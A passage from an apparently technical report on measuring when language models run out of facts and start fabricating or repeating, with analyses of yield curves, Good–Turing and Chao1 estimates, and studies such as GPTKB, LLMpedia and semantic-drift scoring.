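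Models with high precision tended to have low recall. GPT-5 Nano had 82.7% precision and 8.9% recall, while Gemini 3 Flash had 39.3% precision and 34.9% recall. GPT-5.4 had the best combined score, with 67.1% precision and 26.4% recall. The precision figures are probably too low, since 20 web pages contained only 41% of the information in 200. These comparisons are between different models, so they can't show what happens when one model writes more. The number of statements per subject was unrelated to the combined score.

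One of their experiments did vary the number of statements requested, using three models with reasoning off. They expected larger requests to raise recall and lower precision, but changing the prompt had only a limited effect on this balance. The models may have ignored the requested number, or they may have written more and stayed about as accurate, as GPT-4o nearly did after its first hundred words.

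Two other papers from 2026 changed the length instruction, but neither isolates the effect of length on recall. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a prompt that specified both length and structure cut the hallucination rate at 256 tokens from 83.6% to 12.3% in one instruction-trained model and from 72.8% to 14.8% in another. The rate barely changed in a base model that didn't follow the instruction. Either the length or the structure requirement could have caused the drop.

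*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared prompts asking for one short sentence with prompts asking for a detailed answer, using the same 50 questions and retrieved documents. The short answers were more faithful to the documents. After a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored higher, at 0.824 against 0.714. But the prompts were mainly meant to change length, so a user can't tell from the adjusted scores which prompt gives the more accurate answer.

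## Judging when a model has run out of facts

A yield curve counts the new correct facts in each further stretch of text, so it distinguishes a model that is still adding true facts at a good rate from one that is adding almost no new ones. Precision can fall in both cases, because a model can make more mistakes even while it continues to add true facts.

### Building a yield curve

To judge when a model has run out of facts, a tester divides the output into equal units, such as 200 words of a long answer or one answer in a series of repeated requests. Within each unit, the tester removes claims that repeat earlier ones, checks the rest against a source and counts the correct ones. For example, "Pell was her husband" adds nothing if the answer has already said "She married Hugh Pell". It is less clear whether "She collected mosses near St John's" counts as new if the answer has already mentioned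 Newfoundland, so the tester should decide in advance whether extra detail makes a new fact.

Suppose that a model writes 1,000 words about Agnes Tarrow. These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones about her.

| Words so far | Claims in this block | Restatements | New but false | New and correct | Correct facts so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 400 | 30 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 46 |
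| 600 | 30 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 57 |
| 800 | 30 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 62 |

Every block has 30 claims, so a tester who counted them all would plot a straight line and might conclude that the model had plenty left to say. Merging restatements without checking the facts helps only a little, because the blocks then add 30, 26, 21, 17 and 15 claims, and 14 of the last 15 are false. Only the count of new correct facts shows how little the model had left.

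Checking must be most accurate at the end of the curve. If an automated checker accepts 20% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones, it accepts about three of the 14 false claims in the last block, and the curve rises by nearly four facts instead of one. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, derive a general version of this problem for systems that generate claims, filter them and retrain on the results. As easy discoveries run out, a fixed rate of false acceptances can let in false items faster than true ones. The last few blocks contain few new facts, so a person can check those by hand.

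With repeated answers, the curve's shape also depends on their order. If the most informative answer comes first, the curve will flatten early. The tester can avoid this by shuffling the answers many times and averaging the curves. This isn't possible with a single long answer, because its parts have a fixed order.

### Estimating how many facts have not appeared

How often each fact appears across answers helps estimate how many others are still missing. Suppose ten independent answers about Tarrow contain 200 correct mentions, counting each fact at most once per answer. They cover 80 distinct facts, of which 30 appear in only one answer and 15 in two.

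The *Good–Turing* method, which takes its name from the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next correct mention will be a new fact:

unseen share ≈ facts seen once / all mentions = 30 / 200 = 15%

To see why, suppose we set aside one of the 200 mentions at random. Its fact is new only if it appears in none of the other 199, which is true of 30 mentions.

The 15% is a share of mentions, so it doesn't mean that 15% of the facts are missing. Missing facts are mostly ones that the model rarely states, so their share of all the facts is usually larger. *Chao1*, a formula that the statistician Anne Chao developed for estimating the number of species from a sample, gives a figure for the total:

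total ≈ distinct facts + (facts seen once)² / (2 × facts seen twice) = 80 + 30² / (2 × 15) = 110

By this estimate, 30 of the 110 facts, or 27%, have not yet appeared. The 110 are the facts that the model would eventually state in reply to this prompt, not an estimate of the 120 facts in Tarrow's dictionary entry, some of which the model may never have learned.

Both formulas assume independent samples, but the parts of one long answer are not independent, because a model writing a biography rarely repeats a fact. If each of the 57 correct facts in Tarrow's 500-word biography appears once, Good–Turing gives an unseen share of 100%, and Chao1 requires dividing by zero. If the tester instead sets the temperature to zero and gets ten nearly identical answers, almost no fact appears only once, so the estimated unseen share is close to 0% even if the model could recall many more facts.

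Mistakes in counting can change the estimates a great deal:

| How the tester counts | Distinct facts | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen share | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 80 | 30 | 15 | 15% | 110 |
| Lets through 8 fabrications, each seen once | 88 | 38 | 15 | 18% | 136 |
| Doesn't check, and counts 40 fabrications, each seen once | 120 | 70 | 15 | 29% | 283 |
| Fails to merge 5 facts that appear twice in different words | 85 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 165 |

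Fabrications raise the estimated total so much because a model that makes up a detail often makes up a different one each time, which adds to the number of facts seen only once. Eight fabrications are enough to raise the estimate by 26.

Even with perfect counting, Chao1 gives only a lower bound. It would be about right if every fact were equally likely to appear, but some are much less likely than others. If the model could produce 200 more facts about Tarrow, each with a 1% chance of appearing in the ten answers, about two would appear, once each. The estimate would rise from 110 to 116, although the true total would have risen by 200.

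Rare facts can also make a yield curve look flat too early. Avestimehr and colleagues show that if the frequency of facts follows a power law with exponent α > 1, the output needed to find D distinct facts grows in proportion to D^α. With an exponent of 2, finding twice as many facts takes four times as much text. The last few answers may therefore add few new facts even though many remain.

Avestimehr and colleagues also point out that Good–Turing measures what is missing from one batch of samples, which may differ from what the tester has not yet found. If an earlier prompt revealed Tarrow's birthplace and the ten new answers omit it, the method still counts it as unseen.

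### How many theorems a model can name

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems nine models can recall. This is the largest application of these methods to language models covered so far in this report. They sent each model the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time. They looked up the names in Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, discarded those they couldn't find, and merged names that led to the same page. For diseases, they made 3,000 requests for 50 names each and checked the answers against a medical database with 11,872 entries.

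They then used a *smoothed Good–Turing estimator*, which predicts how many new items would appear if the tester collected t times as many further samples:

new items ≈ h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + h_k n_k

h_s = −(−t)^s × P(Bin(k, 1/(t + 1)) ≥ s)

Here n_s is the number of items seen exactly s times, and k is the highest frequency the formula uses. The last term is the probability of at least s successes in k attempts, where each attempt succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1). The weights alternate in sign, so items seen once raise the estimate and items seen twice lower it.

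| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

The estimates change some rankings. GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 Turbo but has a higher estimated total. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, but this doesn't match their theorem results, in which seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total.

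To test the method, Li and colleagues hid between half and three-quarters of the replies and predicted how many new theorems the hidden replies contained. The predictions were close to the true numbers. However, these tests extrapolated to at most three times as much output as the estimator was given, while the totals in the table extrapolate to 100 times as much.

They chose 100 because the estimates barely changed once t passed about 80, but the formula produces this plateau for any data. For a fixed k, the weight on items seen once cannot exceed k. With k set to 8, which worked best for most models, that weight is 2.7 when t is 3 and 7.7 when t is 100. The other weights level off too, so the plateau is not evidence that a model has few theorems left.

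The totals also depend on the prompt and the temperature. Giving clearer instructions, asking for 20 theorems instead of 10, and raising the temperature increased both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. The calculation treats the 20 theorems in each reply as independent observations, although a model usually avoids repeats within a list.

These results more plausibly measure how varied a model's answers to one prompt are than how much it knows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is very unlikely to know less than a sixth as many theorems as a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Flash's disease curve was almost flat, and the estimate was that 3,000 lists had already revealed 97% of the diseases the model knew. It is far more plausible that the model kept listing the same common diseases.

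### Why a calibrated model must make some things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) also uses Good–Turing, but applies it to the training text instead of the model's output. Its theoretical argument for why models fabricate concerns arbitrary facts, such as an obscure person's birthplace, which a model can't work out from anything else it has learned.

Suppose that 20% of the mentions of such facts in the training text are of facts that appear there only once. By Good–Turing, about 20% of mentions in new text of the same kind will be of facts that the training text never included. A *calibrated* model, in their sense, gives groups of statements about the same total probability as they have in real text. It must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. For any unseen birthplace there are many plausible towns and only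 one right answer, and the model has no way to tell which is right. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. In simplified form:

rate of fabrication ≥ share of facts seen once in training − miscalibration − small error terms

This bound applies to models that have only learned to predict text. Further training can make a model less calibrated and teach it to decline to answer, so the argument doesn't prove that every chatbot must fabricate. It also gives no reason to expect models to get arithmetic wrong or to fabricate answers about facts that appear many times in the training text.

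The argument suggests why a model that has run out of facts would fabricate. Most facts about Tarrow probably appear in the training text once or not at all, and a model that simply continues with plausible text will go on to state details it can't know. But the argument doesn't involve answer length, so it can't by itself explain why precision falls in longer answers.

### Extracting facts on a large scale

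*Recursive elicitation* uses a model's answers to generate further questions. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), Hu, Nguyen and colleagues first asked GPT-4o mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush. The model answered in *triples* of subject, relation and object, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". The researchers then asked about MIT and every other name in the answer, and so on for ten layers. The resulting database, GPTKB, has 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects and cost $3,500 to build.

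Hu and colleagues stopped at ten layers, so GPTKB can't show how many facts the model had left. In a web check of 1,000 triples, 31% were true, 61% were plausible and 7% were false. The share of subjects whose existence the check could confirm fell in deeper layers, to about 70% in the tenth. Some names just continued a sequence, such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

The number of triples per subject is a poor guide to whether the model had run out of facts, because it followed the prompt. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. The model gave exactly 10 triples for 860,000 subjects and exactly 50 for 66,000, and most other subjects had close to 10 or 50.

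Hu and colleagues also repeated the request about Bush 100 times. In the largest group of similar runs, 52 in all, each run gave about 21 triples, but together they gave 79 different ones. Some of the 79 may be the same fact in other words, but the model could clearly produce more about Bush than it did in any one answer.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a later version in *GPTKB v1.5*. It used GPT-4.1, cost $14,136, and has 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects. An automated check found that 75.5% of the triples were true and 19.5% were false. This run also stopped at ten layers.

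*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested whether the process can end by itself by limiting it to narrow topics. With English prompts, GPT-4.1-mini ran out of new names in all 30 runs on ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German companies. The ten runs on Babylon averaged about 1,670 names, with a standard deviation of about 200.

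The runs found different names, so their similar totals don't mean that each had found everything. On average, only a third of the combined names from two Babylon runs appeared in both. If the two runs are the same size, each contains half of the other's names. A run that finds half of another's names has probably found about half of all the names available, which would put the true total at around 3,340. Different spellings inflate this estimate, but probably not by much. In one comparison, 1,060 names from the first run were missing from the second, and only 152 of them had a close equivalent there.

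Other runs did not end. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 names and DeepSeek-R1 190,000, and most of their triples were fabricated. GPT-4.1-mini also failed to finish in Italian, German and French. In Italian, it kept producing variants of names it had already given, such as "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Giordano and Razniewski did not measure accuracy, so their figures can't be used to plot how the number of correct facts grows with output length.

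### Unverifiable claims in LLMpedia

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used the same approach to produce encyclopedia articles. The models wrote about 1.3 million articles without search. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million of them, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about 120,000 in the main runs. Saeed and Razniewski removed generic terms and duplicates from the links in each article, then used the remaining links as subjects for new articles.

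GPT-4.1 nano measured accuracy by extracting up to ten claims from each sampled article and labeling each claim supported, refuted or insufficient, meaning the evidence didn't settle it. Of 1,000 randomly sampled GPT-5-mini articles, 567 had a matching Wikipedia page. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims in those articles, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled.

Saeed and Razniewski report a precision of 97.1% for these articles, but that figure excludes unsettled claims. Factual precision as usually defined is 68.4%.

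| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The first row is based on only ten articles, but the decline continues in the larger samples of 200 subjects. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper about the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski summarise this pattern as "silence, not error".

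That phrase is misleading, because the model made a specific claim every time, and it was the evidence that didn't settle the matter. The companion paper acknowledges that an unsettled claim may be obscure knowledge or a plausible fabrication, but it also says that the model encodes knowledge that the evidence can't cover, which assumes that the claims are true. If a Wikipedia article about Tarrow didn't mention her marriage, it couldn't refute an invented husband. We should therefore expect a low rate of refuted claims for obscure subjects even if the model fabricated a lot.

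Checking more sources sometimes shows whether an unverified claim is true. In one article, about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six unsettled, and other websites supported five of those six. But Saeed and Razniewski found usable evidence on only 311 of the 433 subjects in the random sample that had no Wikipedia page, and it supported 57.6% of the claims about them. They left the other 122 subjects out of the accuracy figures. Any subjects the model had invented would probably be among those 122, so the true share of false claims could be much higher than the 0.6% that the web evidence refuted.

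LLMpedia also shows that a yield curve can flatten while many subjects remain. In the GPT-5-mini run, the share of candidate links that led to a new subject fell from 75.3% in the first article to 6.6% five links away, mainly because articles increasingly linked to subjects already on the list. The University of Oxford alone appeared under 1,814 different names. Yet the run was still adding subjects when it reached its computing limit, and it had not followed the links from 83.6% of the subjects it had found.

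Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three models' first 120,000 articles. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to real differences in the models' factual knowledge. Some of the mismatch could also arise because the runs stopped early, since a subject missing from one model's collection may have been further down that model's queue.

### Testing a flat curve

A flat yield curve shows that a model will give no more correct facts in response to a particular prompt. It may have others stored, since models often fail to retrieve stored facts. The tester can check by changing the prompt and counting any correct facts that are not already on the list.

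Each change needs a control. If ten answers to a new prompt about Tarrow add 15 correct facts, the tester should also collect ten more answers to the old prompt, of the same total length. If those add only two, the new prompt probably made the difference. If they add 14, the original curve was not flat.

The simplest change is to reword the request, for example by asking for an obituary of Tarrow instead of a biography. The tester could also ask about someone connected with her. In the first version of GPTKB, only 8,000 of 318,000 triples about spouses had a matching triple with the spouses reversed. A model's answer about Hugh Pell might therefore include Tarrow, even if its answers about Tarrow never include Pell.

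Asking about subtopics separately can show whether the model has run out of facts about Tarrow's whole life or only about the topics it usually covers. This matters because GPT-4o was less accurate when it had to write at length on one topic than when it could split the same length between two. If questions about Tarrow's childhood add no facts and questions about her expeditions add 20, a single curve for the whole biography does not show the difference.

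The tester can also have the model recall related facts before it answers, for instance by listing the people, places and institutions connected with Tarrow. Saeed and Razniewski tried something similar on 500 GPT-5-mini articles. When the model wrote a short fact sheet before each article, the share of supported claims rose from 89.5% to 93.0%. Raising the model's reasoning effort from "minimal" to "low" instead lowered the supported share to 84.6% and raised the refuted share from 4.5% to 8.2%. Extra reasoning may still bring out new facts, but the tester needs to check them as strictly as before.

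With a detailed reference source, the tester can also ask directly about facts missing from the model's answers. Suppose that 20 facts in Tarrow's dictionary entry never appeared in any answer. The tester could ask about each one several times in new conversations, avoiding questions with only two or three likely answers. If the model consistently gets 12 right, it still had at least 12 facts available when the curve flattened. If it gets none right, it is much more likely to have run out of facts, at least those in that entry.

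## Signs of fabrication in the text itself

The tests above need many answers and a source to check them against. Someone with one biography of Agnes Tarrow and no dictionary can examine only the text itself. Some features of a text change when a model runs short of facts, and repetition is the easiest to notice. Two studies from 2024 measured these changes, mostly in models that are now several generations old.

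### Correct answers, then false ones, then repeats

Ivgi and colleagues treat false claims and repetition as *fallback behaviours*, which a model turns to when it can't recall another fact. In their main test, described earlier, they prompted a model for 25 answers to a question that has at most 15. They also used 100 list questions based on Wikipedia, biographies of 125 people, and list questions about people who don't exist. They tested models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

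One prompt asked for 25 planets in our solar system. The model named the eight planets, then added Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which are real bodies but not planets. It filled the remaining 12 places by repeating the last four. Most lists followed this order of correct answers, false answers and repeats, whichever model wrote them. In one of the exceptions, a list of halogens began with caesium and neon, both wrong, before giving fluorine, bromine and iodine.

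Part of this order follows from the labels. A repeat can only come after the item it repeats, so repeats are bound to be more common late in a list. The tendency for correct answers to come before false ones is more informative, because the labels don't require it.

To measure the order, Ivgi and colleagues label each item 3 if it is correct, 2 if it is false and 1 if it is a repeat. Their *ShiftScore* is the share of neighbouring pairs that keep to the expected order. For a list of n items with labels f, the paper gives it as:

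ShiftScore = (number of pairs in which f_{i+1} ≥ f_i) / (n − 1)

The sign in the formula looks like a misprint. If correct answers come first and repeats last, the labels go down from 3 to 1, so the sign should be ≤. With ≤, the list of planets scores 24/24, or 1. With the printed sign, it scores 22/24, or 0.92, and a list in reverse order would score 1.

Even with the sign corrected, the score is weak evidence of direction. The planet labels would average 0.67 in random order, so a list sorted into three blocks scores far above chance even if the blocks are in the wrong order. Ivgi and colleagues compared the real lists with 1,000 random orders of each and got p-values below 10⁻⁸ for every combination of model and dataset, which shows that items of the same kind cluster together. The test statistic, Mann–Whitney U, is a count and can't be negative, so their observation that it was always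 positive adds no evidence of direction. Their plot of all 95 lists by Pythia-12B is better evidence of which kind comes first, because the correct answers are nearly always at the start.

### Stronger models fabricate where weaker ones repeat

Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, more false ones and fewer repeats. Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself after training on only 2 to 4 billion tokens, but gave more correct answers and more false ones with further training. Models trained to follow instructions repeated less and fabricated more than the versions without that training. Llama 3 70B was an exception. After instruction training, it often ended its list early or changed the subject, so it gave fewer items of every kind.

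The shift from repetition to fabrication in larger models is clearest with invented subjects, because no correct answers exist. One prompt asked for 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist Ivgi and colleagues made up. They counted about 15% of answers as fabricated in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% in larger ones, where repeats made up a smaller share.

These percentages count only the first appearance of each title, so the rise means that the larger models made up more different titles. It doesn't mean that a larger share of the lines was false, because a repeat of an invented title is just as false as its first appearance. But the larger models' lists are more misleading, because 25 different titles look like a real catalogue, while a list that gives the same title 20 times is obviously wrong.

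The same thing happened in ordinary biographies of the least-known people. Larger Pythia models wrote more facts about them and more false ones.

### Measuring repetition

Models often restate earlier content in different words before they repeat whole sentences. In a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, Llama 3 8B first gave mostly correct information about her films, her husband and her children. It then listed two older brothers, Javier and Ignacio, a claim the automated checker marked as false. Next it described her films again in slightly different words, and finally it repeated earlier sentences exactly.

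Ivgi and colleagues track this with a *DiversityScore*, the number of different tokens in a text divided by its total number of tokens. If each word and full stop counts as one token, "She collected mosses. She collected ferns." has eight tokens, five of them different, and scores 0.63. A 100-token passage with 75 different tokens scores 0.75. If the model writes the passage three times, the resulting text scores 0.25.

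Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8. (The paper's statement that they almost never exceed 0.6 is presumably an error for "fall below".) Biographies by the weaker models dropped below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, while those by Llama 3 8B declined more slowly. Because even good writing reuses words like "the" and "in", the score falls with length in any text, so a fair comparison needs passages of the same length.

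The score can't show whether a text is true. A biography that names a new made-up school, employer and prize in every sentence could easily score 0.75.

### Finding where an answer goes wrong

Spataru and colleagues use the semantic drift score, described earlier, to find where a biography goes wrong. As a formula, it is:

score = highest value, over all k, of ½ × (share of the first k facts that are correct + share of the remaining facts that are incorrect)

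Suppose that ten facts about Tarrow have the labels 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0, where 1 means correct. These are four of the nine possible splits:

| Split after fact | Correct before it | Incorrect after it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/3 | 5/7 | 0.857 |
| **4** | **4/4** | **5/6** | **0.917** |
| 5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.800 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 3/3 | 0.857 |

The best split is after the fourth fact, which gives a score of 0.917. Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78 across 500 biographies.

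Spataru and colleagues expect a score of about 0.5 when correct and incorrect facts have no clear order. That is right for a split chosen in advance, because in a random order half of the facts before it would be correct on average and half of those after it would be incorrect. But the score is the highest from nine splits, and at least one usually scores high by chance. The ten labels above can occur in 252 different orders, with an average score of 0.73. A correct first fact is enough to reach 0.78, because the split after it has 1/1 correct before it and 5/9 incorrect after it.

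Longer biographies have the same problem. Llama 2 70B wrote about 44 facts per biography, and 45% of them were correct. If a biography has 20 correct facts out of 44 and begins with one of them, splitting it after that first fact gives a score of at least 0.78, however the other 43 are arranged. Spataru and colleagues can rule out such lopsided splits by requiring a minimum number of facts on each side. With a minimum of three, 45% of the biographies still scored above 0.75.

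A *permutation test* addresses this problem by giving shuffled facts the same advantage. Spataru and colleagues shuffled the labels of each high-scoring biography 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled version scored at least as high as the original. In the ten-fact example, 10 of the 252 possible orders score 0.917 or more, so the probability is 4%. For the real biographies, the paper's main text gives an average probability below 0.02, but its appendix gives a figure a hundred times smaller, less than 0.02% of shuffles.

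Even the larger figure is strong evidence that these biographies get worse. But the test covered only those that scored 0.75 or more, about 40% of the sample, so it doesn't show that the typical biography drifts. The average of 0.78 doesn't show this either.

The claim that drift starts early also needs some caution. In 37% of the biographies, the best split came within the first tenth of the facts. But a share based on one or two facts varies a lot by chance, so biographies with their facts shuffled would often have their best split near one end too. Drift scores also differed little between models. Spataru and colleagues measured 0.77 for Falcon 7B and 0.78 for GPT-4, although the models' precision was 25% and 54%.

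A model can get a high drift score without inventing anything if it moves from relevant facts to irrelevant ones, because the scoring marks irrelevant facts as incorrect too. If a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea goes on to say that Mariah Carey is a singer, the true statement about Carey counts as an error.

For people who appear often in Wikipedia, the drift scores had a single peak. For rarer people, they began to split into a high group and a low group. Spataru and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes gives a few correct facts about an obscure person and then drifts into false ones, and sometimes mixes true and false claims from the start, leaving no turning point for a reader to find.

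### Which signs point to fabrication

| Sign | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loop | "Pallas, Juno, Vesta, Ceres, Pallas, Juno" | Padding. The repeated items may be true or false. |
| Fixed sentence pattern with a new detail each time | "She is a former actress. She is a former model. She is a former Miss World." | Probable fabrication, since every sentence adds a claim. |
| Rephrasing | "She married Hugh Pell. Pell was her husband." | Padding |
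| Generic praise | "Her tireless dedication inspired generations of botanists." | Padding, unless it includes something specific |
| Details borrowed from a related person | A father's student fraternity in his son's biography | Fabrication, but only someone who knows the family would notice |

A loop can consist entirely of reasonable answers. When Ivgi and colleagues asked a model for 25 phases of human sleep, it kept cycling through the same five, including light sleep, deep sleep and REM sleep. The list is useless after the fifth item, but the prompt set its length, so the repetition is not evidence that the first five answers are wrong.

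A more serious sign is a sentence that the model repeats with only one detail changed. In a biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand, Llama 2 70B wrote that she was a former flight attendant, then repeated the sentence to call her an actress, a model, a beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. Spataru and colleagues mark everything after the flight attendant claim as false. A model can also repeat a sentence this way to list true facts, such as the books Tarrow wrote, so the repetition is a reason to check the items, not proof that they are invented.

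Rephrasing adds no new claims, so its only harms are taking up space and affecting automated scores. In the Pataky biography, three statements that she has appeared in films each counted as a correct fact.

Generic praise such as "Her work won wide recognition" is padding because it lacks a claim that a reader can check, such as "Her work won the Linnean Medal." Such praise is also common in human writing about people, so it is weak evidence of fabrication by itself. Nobody seems to have measured whether it becomes more common as a model runs out of facts.

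Borrowed details are the hardest to spot because they are often true of someone else. Llama 2 70B wrote a long and mostly plausible biography of the actor Matthew Perry, which ended with him attending the University of Southern California and joining the Sigma Chi fraternity. According to Spataru and colleagues, Perry had intended to enrol there, and the phrase about the fraternity appears on his father's Wikipedia page. A search for the phrase would find the father's page, which a careless reader could take as confirmation. To check such a detail, the reader has to make sure that the source attributes it to the right person.

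### Loops in newer models

Recent models still repeat themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that loops became less severe as models grew and instruction training improved, but returned in reasoning models. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, found loops in all four Gemma 4 models they tested. When they asked the smallest, E2B, to list the 88 constellations, the first 47 entries of one list were mostly correct and the other 41 were all "Volans".

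This list went from correct answers to repeats with no long run of false ones in between, so the order that Ivgi and colleagues describe doesn't always hold. The request was reasonable, since 88 constellations exist. With reasoning off, E2B looped in seven of eight attempts at this prompt. Across all the models and the eight list prompts in the first test, about 10% of answers contained a loop. No model looped when listing US states or chemical elements.

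A loop doesn't prove that a model has run out of facts. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two rival explanations for loops: repetition in the training text and copying mechanisms in the trained network. Lazaridis and colleagues switched off three neurons in another Gemma model, E4B, and loops fell from 18 to 2 in 96 new answers. The model listed 88% of the correct items before the change and 89% after it, so removing the loops had little effect on how many facts it recalled.

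Suppressing repetition can also make errors harder to see. A *repetition penalty* is a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. With a high penalty, E4B replaced "writeln!", a real command in the programming language Rust, with "writable!", which doesn't exist. Similarly, the higher temperature made Pythia-12B repeat less but give more false answers.

Reasoning models can keep returning to the same ideas without repeating their exact wording. The largest Gemma 4 model spent thousands of tokens on the title of one episode of *The Wire*, proposing an answer, rejecting it and starting again. Lazaridis and colleagues call this *doom looping* and think it may happen when the model can't recall a fact. Their detector looks for repeated text, so it misses many of these cases. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about other methods that look for repeated sequences of words.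 If an app hides the reasoning, a user may see only the final title, stated confidently.

### Late errors and invented subjects in newer models

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how the share of unsupported claims changes from the start of an answer to the end in 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, with reasoning off. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen3 on questions about a wide range of topics. The last two columns are approximate because they combine two separate estimates.

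| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 14% | about 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 87% | about 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 153% | about 28% | 17 |

This supports the older finding that errors become more common later in an answer. Chakrabarti also concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but that conclusion depends on measuring the rise in error rate in relative terms. A model that starts with a 63% error rate can't double it. The 32B model's error rate rose by fewer percentage points than the 4B model's, and it ended much lower than the smallest model's starting rate.

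The study also found that unsupported claims tend to follow one another. In Qwen3 8B's answers, about 50% of claims that came right after an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with about 29% of those after a supported one. Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both kinds of claim, which reduces but doesn't remove the effect of differences between subjects. Whatever the cause, a reader who finds one false claim has good reason to check the next. Claude labeled the claims using web search, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

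Newer models sometimes decline to write about things that don't exist, which the Pythia models never did. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on invented terms and names. They made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what a term meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models that declined most often on invented terms also tended to decline more on real ones.

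The format of a request can force a model to invent items. *Padding to k* (2026) tested eight open models on extracting lists from documents, which is a different task from recall. On 105 documents that contained nothing to extract, 34.9% of outputs listed at least one item. When the software required at least one item, 82.4% did. An item in a list of fixed length is therefore weaker evidence than the same item in a list whose length the model could choose.

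### Fabrication that leaves no sign

A text can be almost entirely invented and show none of the signs above. When Spataru and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B about Steve Cummins, it wrote that he was a rugby league player, named four clubs and gave him a place in the Great Britain team. Only one of these claims was correct. The passage is short and specific, doesn't repeat itself and contains no praise. The false part starts so early that the reader has no reliable text to compare it with.

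Newer models also fabricate without hedging. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked models for code that relied on things that don't exist or can't be done. Of the answers that went along with the request, 66% were confident fabrications with no warning. Their median length was 2,239 characters, against 2,953 for refusals, so a reader who took length as a sign of fabrication would have been misled. In other tests, however, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false answers tended to be longer than true ones.

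A lack of obvious signs of fabrication is weak evidence that a text's claims are true, particularly if a capable model wrote it. For example, the sentence "In 1902 she married the surveyor Hugh Pell, with whom she had three daughters" contains two errors and two correct facts, but its wording doesn't show which details are wrong.

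## Testing whether a warning sign tracks truth or only length

The way a model produced a biography might show which details are false, even if the wording does not. A reader with no reference work to check can look at the probability of each word, the consistency of the details when the model is asked again, and the model's stated confidence. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) lists these signs alongside probes of a model's internal activity. A detector turns a sign into a score and flags whatever passes a threshold. If both the score and the number of errors rise with length, a detector that only measures length can seem to detect false claims.

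### Token probability and entropy

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. *Entropy* measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as more tokens become plausible.

Both measures show uncertainty about the next token, which may be unrelated to whether the statement is true. A model might split its probability between "married" and "wed", although either would be true of Agnes Tarrow. It might also give "three" a probability of 0.95 before "daughters", although she had two.

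The total probability of a sentence also depends on its length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token sentence has a probability of 35% and a 20-token sentence has 12%. *Perplexity* removes this direct effect by averaging over the tokens, and is 1.11 for both sentences.

### Checking one claim against other samples

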